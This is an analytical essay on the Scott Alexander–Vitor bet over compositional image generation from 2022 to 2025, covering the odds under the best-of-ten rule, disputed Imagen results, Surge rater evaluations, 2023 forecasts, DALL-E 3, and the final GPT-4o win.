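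### How ten tries change the odds

Let p be the per-image success rate, the share of single images that are right in every detail. All ten images for a prompt fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰, so the generator passes the prompt with probability

s = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

Suppose that the five prompts are equally hard and that the images succeed or fail independently. The probability of passing at least three prompts is then

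10s³(1 − s)² + 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵,

where the terms cover exactly three, four and five passes. For p = 10%, s is 0.65, and the terms add up to 0.34 + 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.77. The last column of the table shows how often the same generator would win if it had only one image per prompt.

| Single images that are correct (p) | Chance of passing a prompt (s) | Chance of winning the bet | Chance with one image per prompt |
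|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |

A generator that gets one image in fifteen right has an even chance of winning the bet, and one that gets one in five right is almost certain to win. If a prompt passed only when all ten images were correct, a generator would need to get 93.3% of images right to have an even chance. Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, complained that no school pupil gets ten tries at every exam question.

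The bet allowed multiple attempts, but it was harder to win because a single picture had to get every detail right. The raven prompt has about eight conditions: a woman, a library, a raven, a key, the three relations that place them, and the style. A generator that met each condition 71% of the time, independently, would get the whole picture right in only about 6.5% of images. So even a system that usually gets each detail right could be close to the even-chance level.

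### Why the prompts mattered more than the average

The prompts were not equally hard. When Surge raters judged images from DALL-E 3 in January 2024, they passed nine of its ten cat pictures, but it still failed on the bell on the tail, the lipstick on the fox and the key in the mouth. Such differences can raise or lower the chance of winning. If all five prompts have a per-image success rate of 5%, the chance is 32%, but it rises to 53% if the cat prompt is certain to pass. If all five have a rate of 10%, the chance is 77%, but it falls to 28% if two prompts are impossible, because the generator then has to pass all three of the others.

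Alexander needed at least one correct picture for each of three different prompts, so he could win with only three correct pictures out of fifty. He could also lose with twenty, if those were all the cats and all the farmers. A reader who argued in 2025 that Vitor had in effect predicted "2 or fewer successes in 50 generated images" was right about the minimum Alexander needed, but overlooked that Vitor could still win with more successes if they all came from one or two prompts.

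Vitor's request for five prompts may have helped Alexander. The original offer depended entirely on the raven scene, which turned out to be one of the harder ones. Under the final terms, Alexander could win even if the generator failed that scene every time.

DALL-E 2 passed none of the five prompts when Alexander tried them in 2022. The limit of ten tries per prompt would not by itself have kept it from winning. In Conwell and Ullman's experiment, which used prompts that described only a relation between two things, participants accepted 22% of its images. A model with that success rate on every prompt would win a bet on these terms more than 99% of the time. On the harder captions that Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tried, DALL-E 2 produced at least one acceptable image for five of fourteen. If it had the same chance of passing each of Alexander's prompts, it would have won about one time in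 four. Alexander's prompts were hard for DALL-E 2 mainly because they combined several relations with unlikely details.

It is less certain how far DALL-E 2 fell short. A generator with a 5% chance of success on each image, whatever the prompt, would produce fifty wrong images in a row about 8% of the time. So if Vitor's claim meant that composition would stay out of reach until machines had general intelligence, Alexander needed only a modest improvement. In 2025, Vitor called the examples "a bit too easy" but also said that Alexander would have lost a two-year bet. Both can be true, since existing methods may take three years to handle prompts that are a poor test of an AI-complete problem.

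### The bet as a test of reliability

A win would show that a generator could produce at least three of the scenes within ten attempts each. It would not show how often a user could expect the right picture, because generators with p = 10% and p = 95% might both win. The number of correct images among all fifty, which is not used under the best-of-ten rule, would give a direct estimate of the average success rate on these prompts. The standard error would be about 6 percentage points if the true rate is 20%.

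A win is even less informative if the test can be repeated. The terms described one test of one model on one day. At p = 5%, a generator would win that test about a third of the time, but it would win at least one of three independent runs more than two-thirds of the time. The terms did not specify whether Alexander could try several models and pick the best, or whether either side could ask for a rerun.

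The prompts were also fixed and public for three years, so a model could have won because they were in its training data. In 2025 a reader suggested that the terms should have had Gwern or someone else supply new prompts of similar difficulty. That would have made the bet a better test of general ability, but it would also have led to more arguments about which prompts were similar enough.

### Other wagers of 2022

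Bets on AI were popular that summer, but the best-known offer had nothing to do with pictures. After Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, proposed a $100,000 bet against it. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of five things in 2029:

- follow a film and explain its characters' motives
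- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn mathematical proofs written in natural language into a form that a computer can check

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and others raised the total to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong about* that Musk had not replied. Marcus wrote in September that Musk had not accepted. The bets that Marcus and Alexander discussed in June were also about language models and general intelligence.

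In its 2022 post, Surge offered to raise the stakes on the image prompts and invited Marcus to take the other side, but Alexander's 2025 account mentions no such side bet. In December 2022, Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, by the end of 2023. This forecast covered the same five prompts, with an earlier deadline and a different judge, so it was not an independent test of what generators could draw. Other people may well have bet on image generators in 2022, in comment threads or on Twitter, but the Alexander–Vitor bet is the only one whose terms and outcome are easy to trace.

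## September 2022: a claimed win, an outside evaluation and a retraction

Google announced two generators soon after DALL-E 2, Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, but did not let the public use either. Alexander wanted to try the five prompts on one of them and appealed to his readers for help in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 237*. A reader who worked at Google asked for permission, got it, and ran the prompts on both models. In September, Alexander announced on Astral Codex Ten that he had won. He gave these scores out of five:

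- Imagen: 3
- Parti: 2, with a third scene right in the eleventh image
- DALL-E 2: 0
- Stable Diffusion, released in August by the company Stability AI: 0

He forgot to test Midjourney, another new generator.

Alexander gave Imagen a pass on the cat, the llama and the farmer. The pass on the farmer was somewhat generous, because Google's rules meant the people had to be robots, and only one robot's small hat suggested farming. Imagen failed on the raven and the fox, although it made the whole raven picture look like stained glass.

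Alexander thought Imagen's result was good enough to win the bet and was "some evidence" that scaling and normal progress could improve composition. He did not claim that Imagen had mastered composition, but he said he would be surprised if progress stopped there.

Alexander's title said he had won a three-year bet in three months, but the three months don't measure technical progress. As he pointed out, Google had announced Imagen before he and Vitor made the bet, so any ability it had was probably there from the start. The delay came from finding someone who could run the prompts. Testing early had the advantage that the bet's prompts could not have been in Imagen's training data unless Google had retrained it over the summer.

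### How Imagen and Parti differed from DALL-E 2

DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, which had learned language from image captions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler design for Imagen. Its text encoder came from T5-XXL, a language model trained on about 800 gigabytes of text and no pictures. The Google team froze the 4.6-billion-parameter encoder, so training on images did not change it.

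The encoder produces a list of numbers for each piece of the prompt, and the image network can use all these lists while it makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. When the team averaged the lists into one, the results were clearly worse. Two more networks enlarge the picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Both also use the prompt, unlike DALL-E 2's enlarging networks.

To compare encoders, Saharia and colleagues trained small generators with five sizes of T5, the older language model BERT, and CLIP. Larger language models generally produced images that matched their prompts better, and enlarging the encoder helped more than enlarging the image network. On ordinary photo captions, T5-XXL and CLIP did about equally well. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that the team wrote or collected, raters preferred the T5-XXL version in all eleven categories. That result fits the account that CLIP treats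 a prompt as a bag of words, but T5-XXL is also much larger than CLIP's text encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on text alone.

Imagen also depends heavily on a technique called classifier-free guidance, which DALL-E 2 used as well. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt c and once without it. The program then combines the two estimates:

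ε̃ = w·ε(z, c) + (1 − w)·ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture and w is the guidance weight. With w = 1, the program uses the estimate made with the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. This improves the match to the text, but high weights push pixel values out of range and make pictures look garish. The Google team rescaled the values at each step, which let them use higher weights than before. Guidance can only amplify what the encoder supplies, so it is unlikely to fix a binding that the encoder has lost.

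Google had already compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on DrawBench, a test Google designed itself. The prompts included some that Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had used on DALL-E 2, as well as "A horse riding an astronaut". For each prompt, raters saw eight unselected images from each model and chose the set that matched the text better, or said they had no preference. They favoured Imagen by a wide margin. But raters could prefer one set even when both were wrong, so the result doesn't show that any of the images were right.

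In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) instead trained Parti to generate a picture as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 8,192 visual elements. They pretrained its text encoder on ordinary text and captioned images, but found that this helped only marginally. Increasing the model's size helped more, and raters judged that the 20-billion-parameter version matched the prompt better than the 3-billion-parameter version 63% of the time. Yu and colleagues still described many of their test prompts as a strong challenge for Parti, Imagen and DALL-E 2.

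By default, Parti makes sixteen images for each prompt, and a separate model ranks them by how well they fit the text. Alexander did not say whether his ten Parti images had been ranked this way. If they had, Parti got more than the ten tries the bet allowed.

In Alexander's scoring, the only two models that passed any prompts had text encoders trained at least partly on plain text. The other two used CLIP. This agrees with Gwern's diagnosis and with Alexander's guess in May. It is weaker support for "simple scaling", because Imagen's three image networks have about 3 billion parameters in total, while a reader of Astral Codex Ten put DALL-E 2 at 3.5 billion. Google had mainly enlarged and replaced the text encoder. With only five prompts per model, the pattern could be due to chance, and Parti was one image away from equalling Imagen's score.

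### Surge's raters look at the pictures

Many readers thought Alexander had been too generous. In the Astral Codex Ten comments, several scored Imagen at 1 or 1.5 out of five, and one couldn't decide between 0 and 1. Vitor disputed the farmer and the llama, and noted that the only unmistakable bell was in the robot's hand instead of on the animal's tail. Vitor didn't concede, but admitted feeling that this was "just dragging out the inevitable for a few months", and suggested new prompts to avoid the problem with robots. The images had changed Vitor's expectations a fair amount, but not the underlying view. A commenter signing as Emad from Stability AI expected larger models to manage all five prompts within three to six months.

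Edwin Chen then had Surge's paid raters examine the Imagen pictures from Alexander's post. Alexander had published four of the ten images for each prompt, including the best one, so the selection should not have hurt Imagen's results.

Surge AI began by asking raters to guess the prompt from a picture, which it described as just for fun. For the cat picture, raters mentioned a robot and a cat in a top hat, but placed them on a stage or in front of a painted background. Nobody mentioned a factory or said that the robot was looking at the cat. One rater saw a bell around the llama's neck, and another saw it hanging from the snout. In the library scene, the raven sat on the robot's head, and raters took the supposed key for a cane, an umbrella or a donut. Nobody who described the farmer picture mentioned a farmer or a cathedral.

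The bet required a picture to fit its prompt. Asking a stranger to recover the prompt is a much stricter test, because people leave things out when they describe a picture. Someone shown an accurate painting of a man watching a cat in a factory might write "a man and a cat indoors", so omissions are weak evidence against Imagen. A guess that contradicts the prompt is stronger evidence. If a viewer says the bell is on the llama's neck, the picture probably doesn't show it clearly on the tail.

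Surge could have measured how much people normally leave out by asking raters to guess the prompts for drawings made by other raters. It had raters draw robot farmers holding red basketballs in cathedrals, but reported no results from such a test.

The next test matched the bet more closely. Ten raters saw each picture with its prompt and judged whether the picture was accurate. In a separate test, twenty raters used a five-point scale to compare Imagen's pictures with new DALL-E 2 pictures for the same robot prompts. They did not know which model had made each picture.

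| Scene | Alexander's ruling on Imagen | Surge's ten raters on Imagen | Model that the twenty raters preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in a top hat | Pass | 9 of 10 accepted one image, 7 of 10 accepted two others | Imagen, slightly |
| Llama with a bell | Pass | 5 of 10 accepted one image | Imagen |
| Farmer with a basketball | Pass | Rejected | DALL-E 2, slightly |
| Raven with a key | Fail | Rejected | Imagen |
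| Fox wearing lipstick | Fail | Rejected | DALL-E 2 |

Surge concluded that only the cat prompt clearly met the terms and that the bet should stay open. The two standards gave different results for one cat picture, which nine raters accepted even though none of the people who guessed its prompt had mentioned the factory.

Raters split over the llama because some doubted that the round object near its rump was a bell, or thought the robot might be holding it. One thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. The farmer picture did far worse. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, the raters didn't think the robots were inside a cathedral, and most of the balls looked orange.

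The terms required a scene to be "correct in every particular" but did not say how many people had to agree. Imagen would score 0 if all ten raters had to agree, 1 if a simple majority was enough, and 2 if a tie also counted. Alexander needed 3, so his claim fails under each rule. Ten raters are too few to measure opinion precisely, and the 5–5 vote on the llama is compatible with anything from about 24% to 76% approval in a larger group of similar people. But Alexander also needed the farmer scene to pass, and none of the raters approved it.

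The result for the fox picture is a little less certain. Alexander thought Imagen had at least understood that the fox should wear the lipstick, while Surge's raters saw no lipstick. Surge acknowledged that he might have had sharper copies in which it was visible. Visible lipstick alone could not have made the picture a success, because most raters also thought it didn't look like a 3D render, and Alexander had failed it anyway.

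In the comparison with DALL-E 2, raters preferred the older model's foxes because some wore lipstick, and its farmers partly because the pictures included plants and other signs of a farm. Some votes had more to do with style. One rater preferred DALL-E 2's cat pictures because they were cleaner and more satisfying to look at. A split of three prompts to two is about as even as five prompts allow. It suggests that Alexander's 3–0 score exaggerated the difference, though it doesn't overturn Google's result on 200 prompts.

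Surge had a commercial interest in the exercise. It sells human evaluation of AI models, which it calls one of its "flagship applications", so a post in which its raters corrected a well-known writer was good advertising. It had less reason to favour Vitor, since it described itself as optimistic about AI and expected models to pass all five prompts soon. Surge also published the votes and pictures, which let readers check its verdict. Many readers had reached much the same score before Surge got involved.

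### Marcus's objections

Marcus criticized the claim on different grounds. He granted that Alexander "may have won his bet" but mostly questioned what a win would mean. His essay on Google "snookering" Alexander opened with Clever Hans, a horse that amazed audiences in 1904 by stamping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst eventually showed that the horse was reacting to its trainer's posture and expression. Marcus thought Alexander had similarly mistaken a few correct answers from Imagen for real competence.

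Marcus first objected that there were too few prompts. Five coin flips all come up heads 1 time in 32, and he thought a score of 3 out of 5 was weak evidence. The sample size doesn't affect the bet, because both sides had agreed to five prompts. The comparison with a coin is also too harsh. A fair coin lands heads half the time, but a program that arranged shapes at random would almost never draw a cat in a top hat beside a robot.

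The objection is stronger when applied to progress. On Alexander's own scores, Imagen and DALL-E 2 differed on three prompts, and Imagen did better on all three. If the models were equally good, and so equally likely to win any prompt on which they differed, Imagen would still win all three one time in eight. Scientists usually want a much smaller chance than that. With Surge's score, the models differ only on the cat prompt, and the chance rises to one in two.

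Vitor had accepted the rule allowing ten tries per prompt, so Marcus's complaint about it likewise concerns only what a win would mean. In the comments, Vitor now called the rule too lenient but was happy to honour it.

Marcus also accused Alexander of running several models and reporting the one that best supported his case. Statisticians call this a multiple-comparisons problem. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had run only four because he forgot to include Midjourney.

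This objection also applies to the bet. Alexander was entitled to pick the best generator, but he did so after seeing the results. A generator that gets 5% of its images right would win 32% of the time, but if four such generators took the test independently, the chance of at least one winning would be 79%.

That figure overstates Alexander's advantage. DALL-E 2 served mainly as the baseline, and he had named Parti and Imagen in his appeal to readers before he saw any of their results for these prompts. With only those two as candidates, the chance is 54%, still well above 32%. To remove this advantage, a reader proposed using the first round to choose the best model and then running the prompts again on Imagen alone, but Alexander did not report such a rerun.

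Marcus also objected that Alexander had tried the new models only on prompts that the older one had failed. Davis had made the same objection to the language-model test in June. The objection doesn't affect the bet, and it applies less to DrawBench, because Google did not limit that test to prompts that DALL-E 2 had failed.

Marcus also argued that neural networks often succeed on examples close to their training data and fail further away. He cited Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, which could multiply two-digit numbers but failed when both numbers had four digits. The cat prompt was probably easier with a robot than with a man, and one success on it is weak evidence that a generator could draw a robot in a corn field looking at a cat with a hat floating over its back, a harder test that a reader suggested.

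Marcus's last scientific complaint was that Alexander had ignored systematic tests, especially Winoground. He was asking too much of Alexander, because Winoground uses existing photographs and a generator must be adapted before it can be tested on them. Alexander also had no direct access to Imagen and depended on an employee who was willing to run his prompts. But he could have relied more on DrawBench, which Google had already published and which covered far more prompts than his bet.

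The complaint is fairer when directed at Google. Tristan Thrush, Winoground's lead author, had publicly offered to help test Imagen and had heard nothing after almost four months. Marcus had also asked for access without success. He guessed that Google had run the test, failed and kept quiet, but offered no evidence.

Saharia and colleagues gave other reasons for keeping Imagen private. They feared misuse, and part of the training data came from a collection in which an audit had found pornography and racist slurs. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow gender stereotypes about jobs. It also made less realistic pictures of people than of other subjects. When raters compared its pictures with real photographs, they chose Imagen's as more realistic about 39% of the time overall and 44% when the captions involved no people. These are reasons to withhold a public tool, but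 they don't explain why Google could not run a fixed set of prompts for outside researchers and publish the score.

### The reply and the retraction

Marcus had written that Google gave exclusive access to a friendly journalist, and Alexander objected most strongly to the suggestion that the company had used him. In a reply that Marcus added to the essay, Alexander said that any fault was his own and that he had gone around begging for someone to run the prompts. His public appeal in the open thread supports this account. He also worried that accusations of deception would make Google less willing to help amateurs. Marcus still had a point about unequal treatment, since Google had allowed a test for Alexander but had not answered the sceptics.

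Alexander and Marcus disagreed less about the evidence than the essay's title suggests. Alexander stood by his phrase "some evidence" and thought he had been open about how little there was. He said the six unpublished images for each prompt would not change much. He also agreed that Marcus had made useful points about how sure anyone should be after five examples.

Alexander retracted his claimed win in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 245* because of the judgments of Surge's raters, not Marcus's statistics. He reported that most of the people Chen had surveyed thought one or two prompts matched, not three. He added the claim to the blog's list of mistakes and apologized to Vitor.

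Neither Surge nor its raters had any formal role in the bet. Alexander could have insisted on a ruling from Gwern, but he accepted the raters' view instead. Although the terms did not provide for an early victory, they set no penalty for a failed early claim, so Alexander still had almost three years for better models to appear. He promised to revisit the question "sometime in or before 2025".

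## 2023: forecasters expected a win and the judge said no

Alexander's retraction left the bet open until June 2025, but by December 2022 it had also become a forecasting question with a much shorter deadline. He made predictions every winter, and for 2023 he wrote fifty questions on subjects from the war in Ukraine to the price of Bitcoin for readers and forecasting sites to answer. In *Announcing the ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), Metaculus hoped that people would use the set as a common standard for comparing forecasters. Question 41 was whether an image model would win the bet in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction".

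### A different judge and an earlier deadline

The bet's terms left the verdict to Alexander and Vitor, with Gwern to rule if they disagreed. The contest question depended only on Chen's opinion, and he had rejected Alexander's claim three months earlier. The question's deadline was also seventeen months before the bet's.

Chen was a sensible choice, with paid raters and a procedure he had already used once. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) made Alexander the general judge of the fifty questions, so without Chen, Alexander would have ruled on his own bet.

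The change of judge made the question harder to forecast. A Yes required a generator that could draw three of the scenes, and it also required Chen to test that generator and accept the pictures. Suppose a forecaster was 95% sure that some model would satisfy a friendly reader by the end of the year, and 75% sure that Chen would then agree. The right answer for that forecaster was 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%. Someone who thought only about the technology would have entered 95%. (These numbers are invented.)

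At least one contestant saw the problem at the start. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, the contestant listed seven questions where most of the uncertainty was about how the evaluator would judge. The list included question 41, and the contestant noted that its evaluator was not Alexander. The contestant also asked how the evaluators had ruled on similar matters in the past. For question 41, Surge had answered this by publishing its raters' votes on Imagen. Five of ten raters had accepted one of the llama pictures, but Surge had credited Imagen only for the cat.

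### What the forecasters expected

Metaculus hid its users' forecasts until 10 January 2023 so that people entering the contest's "blind" mode could not copy them. Eighty-five users eventually answered question 41. Metaculus gives their community prediction, which is a median, as 90%, with a range of 86% to 91%, so there was little disagreement around it. The figure is undated but is probably the last value before the question closed on 31 December 2023, since the site normally displays that value for closed questions. The median did slightly better than the average user, with a peer score of 3.2. Peer scores compare a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and anything above zero is better than average.

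Traders on Manifold were less confident. In mid-February 2023, one trader was still offering to buy Yes shares at 71%. In early January 2024, before Chen had ruled, the price was 62%. The question had 187 traders.

One of them had put 270 units of Manifold's play money on No in February because of the judge, without forecasting that image generators would stall. This trader agreed with Chen that Imagen had not won in 2022, but thought Surge's post had gone much further than it needed to. The trader believed that Chen wanted pictures from which a stranger could work out the prompt, and that such a judge would be hard to satisfy.

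The trader also tested DALL-E 3 around the end of the year, with two images per prompt. One prompt clearly succeeded, one was borderline, one looked as if it might succeed with more attempts, and two looked hopeless. Surge later tested ten images per prompt and got similar results.

Anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could have run this test from October 2023, when OpenAI added DALL-E 3. If 90% really was the closing figure on Metaculus, it stood for weeks after a simple test would have cast doubt on it. How the two sites work may explain part of the gap. A Manifold trader who has just seen ten llamas without a bell on the tail can profit by pushing the price down. On Metaculus the same person adds one forecast to a median of 85, and many contestants had probably entered a number in January and never updated it. The site gives recent forecasts more weight, but a few new ones can't move the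 median when a large group agrees.

Both crowds generally forecast well. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) compared the two sites with the contest's entrants, about 3,300 of whom took part in the blind mode. Across all the questions, Metaculus scored in the 99.5th percentile and Manifold in the 89th.

Prizes may also have pushed the numbers up. Several readers pointed out that a $500 first prize rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% may do better to enter 90%, because a cautious set of answers rarely finishes first. But only the answers on Alexander's own form counted for the prizes, so this explains little about Metaculus, although some people surely gave the same numbers in both places.

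### Surge tests DALL-E 3 and Midjourney

Chen (2024) published the verdict on 8 January in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. Surge had made ten images per prompt with each generator, and five raters had judged each image for accuracy. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, Midjourney passed none, and the question resolved No.

| Scene | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | Main faults |
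|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in a top hat | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | DALL-E 3 left the hat off one cat. Midjourney fused the man and the cat in several pictures. |
| Farmer with a red basketball | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Most of DALL-E 3's balls looked orange. Midjourney drew no real farmer. |
| Fox wearing lipstick | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | DALL-E 3 missed either the lipstick or the holding. Midjourney mostly fused the fox and the astronaut. |
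| Llama with a bell on its tail | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | DALL-E 3 never put the bell near the tail. Midjourney drew no bells. |
| Raven with a key in its mouth | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | DALL-E 3 never put the key on the raven. Midjourney drew no keys. |

Midjourney left out objects or merged them, much as DALL-E 2 had in 2022. In one farmer scene, the sun was a basketball and trees grew out of basketballs. Chen did not say which version of Midjourney he used. The question allowed any image model, but he did not test Google's Imagen 2, which came out in December 2023. He therefore showed that two well-known generators fell short, which is slightly less than the resolution implies.

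The evaluation was also less open than the one in 2022. Chen reported whether each image passed but not how the five raters voted, so readers could not tell a narrow failure from a unanimous one.

This matters most for the fox, because Chen singled out two of the ten DALL-E 3 pictures as controversial, and either would have given Alexander his third pass. To check his own view, Chen showed them without the prompt to a different group of Surge workers, who write detailed image descriptions for a living, and published two typical descriptions of each. Both writers described the fox in the first picture as floating near the astronaut, and one mentioned red lipstick. In the second, both saw the astronaut holding the fox, but one saw a cherry coming out of its mouth and the other a tongue. Apparently, neither picture showed both the lipstick and the astronaut holding the fox.

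The method was a better guide here than in 2022. "Floating" conflicts with "held", and "cherry" misidentifies whatever was on the fox's lips rather than omitting it. But two selected descriptions per picture are still little evidence, and outsiders can't know what a larger group would have written.

### How longer captions improved DALL-E 3

DALL-E 3 arrived within the two years Alexander had predicted in June 2022, but it solved only two of the five prompts. OpenAI attributed DALL-E 3's improvement in following prompts mainly to a change in the training data.

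Most generators learn from pictures on the web and whatever text came with them. A photograph of a child on a llama may carry the words "Our holiday in Peru". Gwern's complaint about short captions, which also appears in *Image Scaling Works*, concerned the text encoder. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI worked on the captions themselves:

1. It trained a captioning model, a program that takes a picture and writes a description of it.
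2. It trained this model further on long descriptions that covered the surroundings, the colours and the smaller objects as well as the main subject.
3. It ran the model over the training pictures and used the new captions 95% of the time, keeping the original text for the remaining 5%.
4. For users who type short prompts, it had a language model expand them into the long style that the generator had learned from.

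Longer captions help with binding because they make grammar useful during training. The network learns to predict the noise in a picture, given the noisy picture and its caption. The caption "Our holiday in Peru" doesn't specify the colour of anything, so processing its grammar doesn't improve the prediction. With "a child in a red shirt on a white llama", a network that attaches red to the shirt predicts the noise better than one that attaches it to the llama. Over millions of pictures, this pushes the network to use word order. CLIP had improved for a similar reason when researchers added captions with swapped words to its training as wrong answers.

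The expanded prompts may also have helped, particularly with the cat. A language model that rewrites that prompt has to specify who wears the hat, and if it names the cat, the image network receives an unambiguous prompt.

An image generator can learn from better captions only what those captions contain. OpenAI acknowledged that both its captioning model and DALL-E 3 were unreliable about the relative positions of objects. That could explain why DALL-E 3 put the bell and the key in the wrong places. A simpler explanation is that the model tended to produce familiar scenes. Surge's five prompts can't distinguish between the two explanations, because each scene that failed combined an unusual relation with an unusual subject.

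The method also complicates Alexander's argument that larger models would solve the problem. OpenAI did not publish the size of DALL-E 3, so outsiders can't tell how much size contributed, but the captions were a deliberate change of method. That change still fell well short of the new paradigm Marcus thought necessary, since the generator was still a diffusion model with a text encoder and no built-in grammar.

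### Eleven good pictures, nine of them cats

DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 pictures right, or 22%. If every prompt had been equally hard for it, Alexander would have had a more than 99% chance of getting the three passes he needed under the best-of-ten rule. He lost because all eleven correct pictures came from just two prompts. If the correct pictures had been distributed at random among the fifty, that would have happened about once in 22,000 tries.

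A forecaster who knew only the average would therefore have been almost certain of a win. Forecasters needed the success rate on the third easiest prompt, because that prompt would decide the question.

The three zeros are less conclusive than they look. DALL-E 3 had already succeeded with the cat and the farmer, so it needed only one good picture from the thirty of the fox, the llama and the raven. If each picture had a 5% chance of success, all thirty would still fail 21% of the time, so Surge could have got these results from a model that was likely to win. Even 5% seems generous for the llama and the raven, because none of their twenty pictures came close. But if the true rate for the fox was 10%, ten failures in a row would happen about a third of the time, and a second batch might have reversed the verdict.

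### Why the forecasts were too high

A single No doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, but the forecasts can also be compared with what people knew in 2023.

Progress was slower than many had hoped. In September 2022 the commenter from Stability AI had predicted that larger models would manage all five prompts within three to six months. Sixteen months later, the better of the two generators that Surge tested managed two by Surge's count, up from a previous best of one. But DALL-E 3 was drawing real people and farmers by then, while Imagen had been limited to robots. A forecaster who extrapolated from the jump between DALL-E 2 and Imagen, which took a few months, would have expected a larger gain.

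Many prediction market users blamed the judge, and Alexander later described their reaction in Astral Codex Ten as outraged. One user wrote "Are you kidding me?" Another, responding to the question of whether Chen was an asshole, wrote "Clearly he is". Neither user, as Alexander quotes them, named a picture that should have passed.

There is some evidence that Chen was strict. In the 2024 post, he wrote that none of Imagen's llamas had a bell on its tail, although half of his own raters had once accepted one of them. The descriptions written without the prompt, which the bet's terms didn't require, also suggest he was strict.

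Yet he was lenient elsewhere. He passed the farmer on two pictures while conceding that even their basketballs "could have been more obviously red", and he resolved the ambiguity about the hat in DALL-E 3's favor. A judge determined to refuse could have used either point. The terms also required a scene to be "correct in every particular", and an astronaut floating beside a fox doesn't meet that standard. Alexander, who had more reason than anyone to want a third pass, agreed with the ruling. When he reviewed the pictures again in 2025, he found the same faults with the llama and the raven, and wrote that the astronaut "wasn't exactly holding" the one fox with lipstick.

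A different judge might still have counted the fox as held because it hovered in front of the astronaut's chest, which would have brought the count to three and resolved the question Yes on the same fifty pictures. The outcome depended on how the judge read one verb in one image, and knowing more about diffusion models would not have helped a forecaster predict that.

Forecasters therefore most likely reached a figure as high as 90% because they misread the criterion. They had good reason to expect image generators to improve a great deal in 2023, and the generators did. But they treated the question as one about general improvement, when it depended on three difficult details and on a judge who had already rejected a claim of victory. The trader who bought No had made that distinction in February, but was still too optimistic about the technology, guessing that Midjourney version 6 would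 manage the prompts.

The effect of the judge can't be measured exactly, because nobody ran the same question with Gwern or Alexander as judge instead of Chen. The gap between 90% and 62% doesn't isolate that effect, because the two sites had different users and different ways of combining their opinions, and Manifold's traders could still react to the pictures in the first days of January, after the Metaculus question had closed.

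In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311*, Alexander wrote that there had been widespread speculation that the latest generators had already won the bet, but that Chen "says they're not quite there". Chen was still confident that the bet would be won by 2025. He was less sure that it measured understanding, because the prompts weren't very detailed, and he offered to judge a harder bet.

Near the end of 2024, a tester tried the original bet's five prompts on Imagen 3, a newer Google model. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* described Chen as apparently the bet's official judge and "a very strict grader". Chen had judged only the contest question, which had closed a year earlier.

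## June 2025: the bet is won, and its meaning is disputed

The tester who ran the five prompts on Imagen 3 in December 2024 found the result fairly convincing. Imagen 3 returned four pictures at a time, and the tester saw no need to ask for the other six. By the tester's count, it passed every prompt except the raven, where it made several mistakes in composition. It got the llama right in three pictures out of four. A filter blocked one of the cats and at least one of the farmers for no obvious reason.

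Alexander scored the same test in his July 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten and counted three passes: the cat, the farmer and the llama, which now had its bell on its tail. He rejected the raven picture because it wasn't stained glass, and the fox because he saw no lipstick. Even on his lower count, Imagen 3 had the three passes the bet required, from fewer than half the pictures the terms allowed.

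Nobody ruled on it, and a ruling would have been early anyway, because the terms called for a test on 1 June 2025. Alexander tried to reach Chen, who had judged the 2023 contest question, but got no answer. He does not mention asking Gwern, the judge named in the terms. Another user had told him that an Imagen model passed in September 2024, but had not posted the pictures and couldn't remember the details. Alexander decided to wait, since he had only the three passes he needed and would not have won if a strict judge had rejected one.

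### Five prompts, five pictures

On 1 June 2025, with a reader's help, Alexander got pictures from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT. He counted all five scenes as correct, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". The only detail Gwern discussed was the basketball, which Gwern was willing to call red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint, much as people see a white shirt as white under a yellow lamp.

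Vitor conceded in the comments, but added that Alexander's 2022 announcement, made without asking first, had been "a very bad experience".

Some readers were stricter than Gwern. One pointed out that the dark lines in the raven picture, meant to represent the metal strips between panes of glass, often didn't connect, and gave the set a score of four. Another thought the ball was obviously orange. A third saw nothing in the cat picture that identified a factory, but accepted the win. None of them rejected three scenes, and Alexander still had nine unused attempts at each scene.

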